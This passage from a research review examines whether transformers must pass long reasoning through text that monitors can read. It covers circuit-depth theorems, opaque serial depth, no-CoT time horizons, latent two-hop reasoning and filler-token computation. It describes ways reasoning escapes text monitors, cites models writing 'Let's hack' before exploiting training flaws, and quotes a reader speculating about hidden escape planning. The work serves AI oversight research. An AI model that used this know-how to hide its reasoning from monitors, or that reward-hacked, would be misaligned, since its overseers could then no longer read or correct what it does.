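The monitor loses this advantage when the memory consists of vectors. *Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) stores each document as a single vector. When a question comes in, a trained module combines the stored vectors into 16 new ones, which don't correspond to words, and puts them in front of the question. A frozen language model then processes them as if they were tokens.

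On FactKG, a test of checking claims against a knowledge base, this gave 84.33% accuracy, compared with 80.43% when the model read all the documents as text. The vectors also took less than a hundredth of the space. In a text adventure game, where each past turn became a stored document, the agent succeeded 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.6% when its full history was in the prompt.

The method did worse on some other tasks. On a set of medical questions with only 324 tokens of source text, it scored 59%, while a method that shortened the text scored 69%. On questions about stories, it answered "why" and "how" questions better than a system that retrieved passages, but it answered "who" questions worse, perhaps because compression lost the exact names.

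Sampling the tokens of a written note blocks the gradient, but Fallahpour and colleagues send the gradient from the answer back through the frozen model and into the module that produces these vectors. Training can therefore adjust the vectors directly to make the answer more likely, with no pressure to keep them meaningful to people. Such a memory can also connect long chains of computation without passing through text.

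Some designs also change weights during use. Zhoubian and colleagues list several, including Titans, which updates part of its own parameters as it reads. If the software keeps such changes, one call can affect how the next one behaves. Zhoubian and colleagues name drift, instability and a mismatch between the objective and the task as the main risks of changing weights this way. For memories that decide which entries to keep or delete, they list irreversible loss and biased retrieval. A developer who reads only the transcript would have trouble noticing any of these problems.

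### Why transformers update state poorly

Keeping state inside a transformer is harder than storing it in text. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) explains that attention is good at looking up past inputs, but a network with a fixed number of layers can update its representation of the world only a fixed number of times.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain the problem in terms of layers. Suppose a text describes how someone keeps swapping three cups with a ball under one of them. The position after each swap depends on the position before it:

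$$s_t=f(s_{t-1},x_t)$$

Later tokens can use a result only in layers above the one that produced it, so each update moves the state to a higher layer. A 40-layer network that uses one layer per swap runs out of layers after 40 swaps.

Two swaps in a row amount to one larger rearrangement, so a network could shorten the computation by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. This handles 64 swaps in six rounds. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that a broad class of such problems with $n$ steps can be solved with a number of layers proportional to $\log n$, but point out that training may not find the solution. The required depth still grows with $n$. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that no transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem of this type at every length, assuming a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory ($\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{NC}^1$).

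Mozer and colleagues also give conversational examples of this. Asked to think of a number from 1 to 100, a fast version of Gemini 3 said the number was lower than 60, then lower than 41, then higher than 70. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a man who had taken his fishing pole to "the bank". It took this to mean a river bank, but then said he would very likely find a cash machine there.

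Experiments on another model, Gemma2 9B, suggest how such a reversal can happen. The network reached the "river bank" interpretation only in its deeper layers, so the early layers could not use it when processing later words. Newer models make this mistake much less often, and performance on the number game can also depend on training, so these examples illustrate the layer argument better than they prove it.

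Writing the state down gets it back to the first layer, but doesn't ensure that the model will use it. Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that its number was 42, but when the player guessed 42, it answered "lower".

Mozer and colleagues consider writing a poor substitute for inferences that people make automatically, and prefer recurrent networks that carry state forward in their activations. Such networks would have less need to put their working state into text, where a monitor has some chance of reading it.

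## Why long reasoning in a transformer has to pass through text

Mozer and colleagues treat the need to pass long reasoning through text as a weakness of transformers, while Korbak and colleagues see it as an opportunity for safety, because a monitor can read the text.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument applies to standard transformers that generate one token at a time. Its premises differ in how firmly anyone can establish them:

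| Premise | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| Within a forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, either at one position or across to later ones | Theorem, from the wiring |
| Only a sampled token takes information back to the first layer | Theorem, from the wiring |
| A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through tokens | Theorem, from the wiring |
| Some tasks need a chain that long, however one arranges the computation | Mostly conjectures of complexity theory |
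| The most dangerous tasks are among them | Empirical, and still open |
| People can understand the tokens | Empirical |

If all of these hold, a monitor can read at least part of the reasoning behind the most dangerous acts.

The architecture guarantees the first three premises, since a result moves up a layer each time attention passes it on. This guarantee covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. Models often write out reasoning they could have completed within a forward pass, and some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. Nobody knows how many of these cases reflect necessity. The necessity lasts as long as the architecture does, but the propensity can disappear, for instance if training penalises long chains of thought.

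### Circuits of constant depth

To show that a task needs a long chain of steps, one has to rule out every shorter way of doing it. Complexity theorists approach this problem with circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a computation takes with unlimited parallel processors.

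Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass, assuming that each number inside the network uses a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least $k$ of its inputs are 1. The number of gates grows at most polynomially with $n$. Such circuits solve the class of problems called $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

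The result is plausible because a transformer processes all positions at once in a fixed number of layers, and threshold gates can add many numbers in constant depth. This parallelism makes transformers efficient to train, but it also limits what they can compute in one pass.

The limit depends somewhat on how one models arithmetic. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends it to numbers far more precise than any practical computer uses. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead gave every number a fixed length in bits and rounded after each addition, as real hardware does. Such a transformer can't tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd or an even number of ones, and this result needs no unproven assumption. They left open whether the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ limit holds under this kind of rounding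 for some floating-point numbers whose length grows with the input.

A task is beyond these transformers only if it lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, note that nobody has proved that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Researchers rely instead on the widely held conjecture that $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{NC}^1$, where $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to $\log n$.

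### Five balls changing places

The standard example of a problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$ that probably lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ concerns five balls in five places. A text lists swaps, and the task is to say where the balls end up:

| Places swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 2 1 4 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 3 2 5 4 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 4 5 2 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 3 5 2 1 |

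A person who tracks the current arrangement can work through a list of swaps of any length, one easy step at a time. Counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find the final arrangement, because the order matters. Starting from 1 2 3 4 5, swapping places 1 and 3 and then places 3 and 5 gives 3 2 5 4 1, while doing the same swaps in the reverse order gives 5 2 1 4 3.

Constant-depth circuits can still solve the problem with three or four balls, but Barrington proved in the 1980s that with five it is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. A constant-depth threshold circuit for five balls would therefore yield one for every problem in that class. If the conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for lists of every length without writing anything down. Merrill and colleagues show that following the variables of a Python program includes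 the same problem, as does tracking chess moves when each move gives only the starting and target squares.

The words "lists of every length" matter because combining swaps in pairs, as with the three cups, handles 1,024 swaps in ten rounds and about a million in twenty. If each round takes a layer or two, a 60-layer network has enough layers for any list that would fit in its context. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results apply only to sufficiently long inputs and don't rule out transformers solving hard problems when the inputs are short.

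Planning may be a better example for safety. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind cite planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices with uncertain results, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Under widely believed conjectures, even circuits whose depth grows with $\log n$ can't solve this planning problem, so combining steps in pairs would not be enough.

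Trained networks can also do worse than the theory allows. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-ball problem. Those that had to answer at once mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers, while those that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved the task. Because the written steps also gave these networks more information in training, Li and colleagues also trained networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back. These networks didn't solve the task, so the benefit came from reading the text. Merrill and colleagues also found that transformers with a fixed number of layers failed to learn a closely related problem, while a simple one-layer recurrent network learned it.

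### A proof that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit on transformers with several layers without relying on unproven assumptions. In their task, a text gives several functions as tables, and the network must apply them in order, looking up each result in the next table. The function applied last comes first in the text, so the causal mask prevents the positions that hold its table from using the later text that determines which entry is needed.

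A transformer with $L$ layers can't compute a chain of $L$ such functions if

$$H\,d\,p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads (separate attention computations within a layer), $d$ the dimension of each head and $p$ the number of bits per number. One more layer makes the task easy for a small network. So does a chain of thought with $L$ steps, even in a network with a single layer. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first provable benefit of chain of thought that depends on no conjecture.

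However, the inequality is far from anything seen in practice. Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, has 4 heads of dimension 256 and 16-bit activations, so $Hdp=16{,}384=2^{14}$. For a network of this width with only two layers, $n^{2^{-8}}$ would have to reach $2^{14}$, so the text would need at least $2^{3584}$ tokens. The proof shows that writing can be necessary, but not when a real model has to write.

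### What writing a token adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't cover a transformer that reads its own output. Li and colleagues showed that a constant-depth transformer that can write $T$ tokens before answering can compute anything a circuit with $T$ gates can, however deep the circuit is.

In the proof, the network writes the value of each gate as one token. For example, suppose a circuit has two inputs, its third node computes NOT of the first input, and its fourth computes AND of the second input and the third node. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the text starts as "0 1". The network's position vectors encode which gate comes next and where that gate's inputs are. Attention fetches the 0 at position 1, the MLP turns it into a 1, and the network writes the 1. At the next step, attention fetches the values at positions 2 and 3, both 1, and the network writes 1. Each step can read earlier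 values from the text, so the depth used to compute them doesn't count toward the depth needed for the next gate.

How much the written tokens help depends on how many there are. A chain of ten binary tokens has only 1,024 possible contents, so a circuit can examine all of them in parallel and keep the one that the network would have written. If the chain grows only with $\log n$, there are still few enough possibilities for a constant-depth circuit to try them all, so the written steps take the fixed-precision transformer no further than constant-depth circuits. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise finds that a logarithmic chain adds little, while a chain that grows in proportion to the input helps with inherently sequential problems. The five-ball task needs this longer kind of chain, with one arrangement written for each swap.

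### Counting the steps between tokens

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah introduced opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation between interpretable bottlenecks. They introduced it to give a number for a particular model, which results about inputs of unlimited length don't provide.

One first marks certain nodes of the computation as interpretable. In a language model, these are normally the input and output tokens. The rest of the computation consists of functions that turn interpretable nodes into further interpretable nodes. The depth of such a function $f$ is

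$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\in C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ runs over circuits that compute $f$ and $P$ over paths through each circuit. The opaque serial depth of the whole system is the largest such depth at any interpretable node. A gate may combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The size of the circuit may grow only as a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without this restriction, a gigantic table listing the output for every possible input would make almost any computation look shallow.

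The algorithm that computes the figure works backwards from each interpretable node:

1. Find the depth of the operation that produced the current node. Combining $n$ numbers, as in a sum, takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs.
2. Add the largest depth found among that operation's inputs, working them out in the same way.
3. Stop at any interpretable node.
4. Take the largest total over all starting points.

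The paper's example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The units use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), for 2 steps. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the results in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), for 4 steps. The output unit also multiplies (1) and adds (2), for 3 steps. The total is $2+4+3=9$ steps.

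The same method works for a real model. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, of which 22 use a sliding window of 512 tokens and 4 attend to the whole context. A sliding layer has depth 169. At the maximum context of about 32,000 tokens, a full-attention layer has depth 181. Turning the first token into a vector and the last vector into token scores adds another 48 steps:

$$22\times169+4\times181+48=4{,}490$$

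Brown-Cohen and colleagues give these figures for the whole family, calculated both by hand and with a program they released:

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

These numbers count steps, and a step is a single operation such as an addition, not a thought. Just multiplying a vector of 1,152 numbers by a weight matrix takes 12 steps.

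For a transformer with $L$ layers, activations of dimension $D$ and $T$ tokens, the depth grows as

$$O\big(L(\log T+\log D)\big)$$

The $\log T$ term comes from attention, which adds up contributions from up to $T$ positions, and the $\log D$ term comes from matrix multiplication, which adds up $D$ products. The network repeats both operations in every layer, so doubling the layers increases the number of steps much more than doubling the context. For Gemma 3 1B, doubling the context adds just 8 steps, while doubling the layers would nearly double the total.

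### Why the figures are upper bounds

The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the function, and finding that circuit is probably intractable. But the program that runs a network describes one circuit that computes the function, so the true depth can't exceed that circuit's depth.

The small network above has a true depth of 1, not 9. It has a single input and uses ReLU, so it computes a function of one number whose graph consists of straight pieces, and the definition accepts any such function as a single gate.

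For real models, the gap is unknown. The program's figures are about 28% above the hand calculations because it misses simplifications. For instance, it may count adding a constant to a sum as an extra step, when the constant could be included in the sum. Sheffield and colleagues later lowered the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. The reduction comes partly from cleverer calculation and partly from allowing more powerful gates, so it doesn't directly measure how loose the earlier bound was.

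An upper bound suits a guarantee because, if it is loose, the model can do even less serial computation out of sight than the bound allows. Upper bounds are less reliable for comparing models, since a higher bound might only reflect a less careful calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLP blocks for each token. The two models use a similar number of parameters per token, but the program calculated a depth of 4,096 for the mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma. The researchers suggest that mixture-of-experts models are likely to have lower depth in general, but this one also had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, which must account for much of the difference.

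### The natural-language prior

How meaningful an opaque serial depth is depends on which nodes are counted as interpretable. If a model wrote its tokens in a private code, counting them as interpretable would make the depth look small even though nobody could follow the reasoning.

The main reason to count them is the natural-language prior. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text that people wrote. To predict what follows "therefore" or "carry the 2", it has to use these words much as their writers did. When the network later writes a chain of thought, the words start out with those meanings.

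Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on this prior when training has optimised the text directly to imitate or please people, and when other pressures on the text have been weak. The chain of thought of a model that has had only pretraining and instruction tuning meets both conditions. The case is weaker for a reasoning model, because reinforcement learning also rewards its chain of thought for being useful. They expect this pressure to be much weaker than pretraining's in current models, but share Korbak and colleagues' worry that it could increase greatly. The prior doesn't apply to a transformer's internal activations, because nothing trained them to resemble language.

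The prior covers only the content of intermediate results. Levy and colleagues point out that these results need not explain how the network got from one to the next. Suppose a system revises a whole draft at once, and one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the answer changed, but not why. An ordinary chain of thought often includes reasons because the human reasoning it imitates includes them.

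### Natural-language-rooted nodes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which nodes are interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues, working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published stricter rules in September 2026. They call a node natural-language-rooted if it meets these criteria:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at this node, because this is how the tokens get their ordinary meanings. Code, data files and images count as well as prose.
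- The node outputs only tokens whose meanings come from pretraining, apart from a few markers with a fixed function, such as the one that ends a text. New vocabulary or raw vectors would have no ordinary meaning to start from.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data. Without this rule, a developer could satisfy the other criteria on paper while using text merely as packaging.

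Sheffield and colleagues illustrate the packaging problem with a system that converts its activations into long blocks of text and back at every step. The text might read like plausible guesses about what the model is thinking, but if the system can recover the activations almost perfectly, it works just like one that passes them on directly.

They also state separately, though the other criteria already imply it, that no gradient may pass back through the tokens during training.

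The measure based on these nodes is called natural-language-rooted-node-separated (NLS) depth. A system has NLS depth at most $D$ if some circuit with at most $10^{26}$ gates computes the same function and no path through that circuit runs for more than $D$ gates without reaching a natural-language-rooted node. A gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one.

### Working out the formula

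For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden dimension $d$ and sequence length $S$, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

The step count for a layer comes mostly from the long sums it has to do one after another. Three run over the hidden dimension $d$: one to compute queries, keys and values, one to combine the results of attention, and one for the MLP's input projection. Another runs over the dimension of an attention head and takes 7 steps if that dimension is 128. Another runs over the $S$ positions. The last runs over the width of the MLP, which is usually $4d$, so it takes $\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+2$ steps. Smaller operations add about 8 steps, so the constant is $2+7+8=17$.

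Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a sequence length of 131,072. Since $8{,}192=2^{13}$ and $131{,}072=2^{17}$,

$$60\times(4\times13+17+17)=60\times86=5{,}160$$

Doubling the sequence length raises this only to 5,220, and doubling the hidden dimension raises it to 5,400, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 10,320. For Gemma 3 1B the formula gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues worked out in detail, even though most of that model's layers use sliding windows.

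The figure of 5,160 applies to the longest single pass, and it stays the same even if the model writes for hours, because each token it writes ends one opaque path and starts another. Text memories, written summaries of earlier context and messages between agents don't increase the depth, as long as they are in natural language. Memories stored as activations increase it, as do looped and latent-reasoning designs.

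Ordinary growth in model size will increase NLS depth only slowly. Among open models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Sheffield and colleagues assume that this number grows with the square root of training compute, so depth grows with the eighth root of compute. If compute increases fivefold each year, as it has in the past, depth grows by a factor of $5^{1/8}\approx1.22$ a year and doubles every three to four years. They found no open model with a natural-language chain of thought whose NLS depth was above 17,000.

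Depth is still only a rough guide to what a network can do without text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, has an unusually high depth because it repeatedly rescales small groups of numbers. Each of its 61 layers does this twice, taking about 100 steps each time, for a total of about $61\times2\times100=12{,}200$ steps. Each operation handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't be doing hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure and suggest that a better one might weight each path by how much computation it contains.

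### Why garbled text still counts

Sheffield and colleagues deliberately let a token count as natural-language-rooted even if it isn't readable. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's chain of thought into fragments that nobody can follow, the model's NLS depth stays the same.

The measure is meant to be one that developers can calculate before training, when they can still change the architecture. Nobody can know at that point how readable the model's reasoning text will be after training, or how much intervention it would take to keep it readable.

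A rule that only legible text counts would also tempt developers to train the chain of thought to look like good English. This training might correct harmless drift, but it might also produce clean prose that no longer reflects how the model reached its answer, and it could make the mismatch harder to notice. Sheffield and colleagues weakly favour leaving such a rule out. They also suspect that keeping text legible and honest will be easier in models with low depth.

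Their choice separates two questions that Korbak and colleagues combine in their argument: how much serial computation can happen between tokens, and whether the tokens are still worth reading. NLS depth measures the first but gives little information about the second, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend using it alongside direct tests of monitorability.

### Short, parallel and coded reasoning

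The argument doesn't cover harmful acts that take little reasoning. An agent that already controls a company's payments could misdirect one with a single decision. A long chain of thought offers no protection against such quick decisions, because it may contain all the working for the assigned task while the decision to misbehave happens within a forward pass. Korbak and colleagues expect that many of the worst risks, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, require planning. But they call it an open question whether the most serious harms in general require it, especially as people entrust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.

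Depth also limits the length of the longest chain of steps, but not the total amount of computation. A network that can score one candidate plan might score 1,024 of them in parallel, then find the best in ten further steps by repeatedly comparing them in pairs and keeping the better of each pair. Sheffield and colleagues accept that a model can consider many strategies in parallel, but argue that a dangerous plan will probably still need rounds of development that each build on the last, and so will have to go through text. This seems reasonable for long projects, but it is a judgement about such plans and does not follow from the circuit theorems.

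The theorems also don't require the tokens to mean anything to a human reader. In Li and colleagues' proof, the chain of thought is a string of zeros and ones, each the value of one gate in a circuit. This string satisfies the theorem, but a person reading it couldn't tell what the circuit was for.

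## What a network can compute without writing it down

The upper bounds on depth for large transformers allow thousands of small steps in a row between one token and the next, none of which appear in the text. A model may complete a whole task within those steps and answer at once. It may also produce meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, and calculate at those positions. Or it may write an ordinary chain of thought that leaves out what decided the answer.

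### How much fits into one pass

In June 2026, Gould and colleagues published *Think Fast*, a set of tests for models answering without a chain of thought. They report a 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes (95% interval 0.84 to 62 minutes). Using data from 2019 to April 2026, they predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

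A follow-up post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, applies 37 of these tests to a newer OpenAI model. In 31 of them the answer is a single token, and the other six require longer output, such as a program. Progress was uneven:

| Test, without chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% | too long to measure |
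| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Combining the tests into one horizon proved difficult. The method fits a curve to the chance of success $p$ on a task that takes people time $t$, where $h$ is the horizon:

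$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,\ln\frac{t}{h}$$

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 31 single-token tests, so the fitted curve was almost flat, with $a=-0.276$ and a horizon of $h=150$ minutes. On this curve, the chance of success is 80% for one-minute tasks and still about a third for 32-hour tasks, although the researchers would be surprised by any success on tasks that long. They therefore added ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the horizon from 150 minutes to about 19, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

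A commenter objected that the imaginary failures largely produce this result, and that the real data would fit a success rate of around 50% on new tasks of 2 to 4 hours. With just one imaginary test of 32-hour tasks, the median estimate is 1.6 hours. The commenter's preferred reading, which seems safer, is that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would be above 8 minutes. The increase over GPT-5.5 is clearer in the raw scores, where Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 tests, with a median gain of 12 percentage points.

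Minutes of human work are also a poor measure of serial depth, because people are slow at recall and arithmetic that a network can do in parallel. The lookup test is more direct because each link depends on the one before, and Astra followed ten links in a row without a mistake. Such tests measure only behaviour, so they can't show what kind of design made this possible.

Readers of the post disagreed about how dangerous this is. One argued that even four minutes of hidden planning is enough to consider an escape, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short to evade good monitors or plan an ambitious project, but found the trend extremely worrying. Repetition helps less than it might seem to in an ordinary transformer, because short deliberations can't combine into a long one unless information passes between them through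 the text.

### Questions with a missing middle

Researchers often study unwritten reasoning with two-hop questions, in which a model needs one fact to find another. For example, to answer "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", the model must first identify the animal as a spider.

Language models often get such questions wrong even when they can state each fact on its own. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later studies found that a network often identifies the intermediate item (here, the spider) but its higher layers don't use it.

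The order of the layers may explain some of these failures. If a network identifies the spider only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could look up how many legs it has. Biran and colleagues tested a remedy in 2024 by copying the state from a late layer back into an earlier one. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

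Pretraining alone teaches the skill slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models three people's birth years, then three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. It then asks for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing would score 33.3%. Among 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, only the transformers did better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Astra's ten perfect lookups show that the limit depends heavily on the model.

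### Reading a step that nobody wrote

A correct answer alone doesn't show that a network computed an intermediate step, since it might have memorised the answer. Researchers at Anthropic looked for such steps inside several Claude models (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates the network's internal state into words that it might go on to produce. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The researchers calculated how small changes in this vector affect the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

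$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into token scores as the model usually does gives a ranked list of words. Because $J_\ell$ is averaged over many texts, the list shows what the vector generally disposes the model to say, not just what the model is about to say in one particular text.

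For the question about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the spider component with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, swaps like this produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

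One possible explanation was that the "ant" component already contained some of the answer "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate item took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, typically by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number.

Longer calculations also proceed step by step through the layers. When Opus 4.5 calculated $(4+17)\times2+7$, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in higher and higher layers. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 planned to end a line of verse with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". Replacing the planned word with "light" produced "the morning light", so the planned rhyme affected the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen found no strong evidence of this kind of adaptation in smaller models, but the evidence for it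 here comes from a single couplet.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this set of readable concepts to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a small amount of information that many parts of the brain share. The readable part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's state. When the researchers removed its ten strongest components at each position across many layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held results that the workspace would otherwise have held.

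A monitor using this lens would miss some computations. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no character count. The count appeared only when someone asked Claude for it or for something that depended on it. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might be just as hard to see. The lens also works only for concepts with single-token names, so a plan without such a name may not show up clearly. The researchers therefore don't claim that reading the workspace is enough to detect every sophisticated plan.

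### Training the steps out of the text

Training can move steps from a model's text into its forward pass. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber started with a model that wrote out its working. They deleted the first part of the working from the training examples, trained the model again, and repeated this until only the answer was left. A small GPT-2 model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way, with up to 99% accuracy.

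The upper bound in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* doesn't change, because the model has the same layers before and after this training. It learned to use its existing depth better. Multiplication suits this well because the network can compute the 81 products of single digits in parallel. The experiment also shows that a model may write out steps it could learn to do without.

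Training a model to write certain text can shape its hidden computation even when it doesn't write that text. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They tested how it reported on work containing a fabricated software bug, without asking for a reflection. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. Removing the lens components for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on concepts that the model never wrote down.

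### Dots as working space

Each additional token gives a transformer another position at which to compute, whatever the token means. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether this extra computation explains why chain of thought helps. Replacing the reasoning with dots, up to the length of a long chain of thought, gave no benefit.

A year later, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can learn to use such filler tokens. In one of their tasks, a network has to say whether any three of the given numbers add up to 00, if one adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes:

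1. Adding 22 and 13 gives 35.
2. Adding 75 to 35 gives 10 in each column, and so 00.

A network can give each dot one pair of numbers. One layer adds the pair, the next checks for a third number that completes the sum, and the answer position checks whether any dot has a match. Four numbers form six pairs, so six dots are enough.

A transformer with 34 million parameters solved this task perfectly with dots and failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the problem into parallel parts. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use them.

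Dots make the computation wider but not deeper. If their number grows only polynomially with the length of the input, a transformer that uses them stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$. If the usual conjecture holds, no single transformer of this kind can solve the five-ball task for lists of every length.

Large models have since begun to benefit without special training. Brauer and colleagues describe tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Their own experiments used two open-weight models. They gave the models dots or numbers between the question and the answer:

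| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find the last letter of a name that the question only describes | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, because the causal mask stops those positions from attending to the question. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition, so the effect is not universal. When given examples and told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with dots and to 46% with counting.

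To see what the models computed at the dots, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's state into token scores as though it were the last layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first fact appeared early in the row of dots, the second later, and the sum in the top layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing.

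To test whether the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues copied the KV cache entries for the dots from one question into another. The answer to the first question typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate outputs. It became the output 13% of the time, so the dots influenced the answer but didn't fully determine it.

Someone with access to the network's internal state can learn much more than a reader of the text, who sees only dots. An automatic method that used another language model to choose among the decoded candidates recovered the intermediate values 82–94% of the time. These tasks all had clear intermediate values with short names, so a vague plan might be much harder to recover.

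### Explanations that leave out the cause

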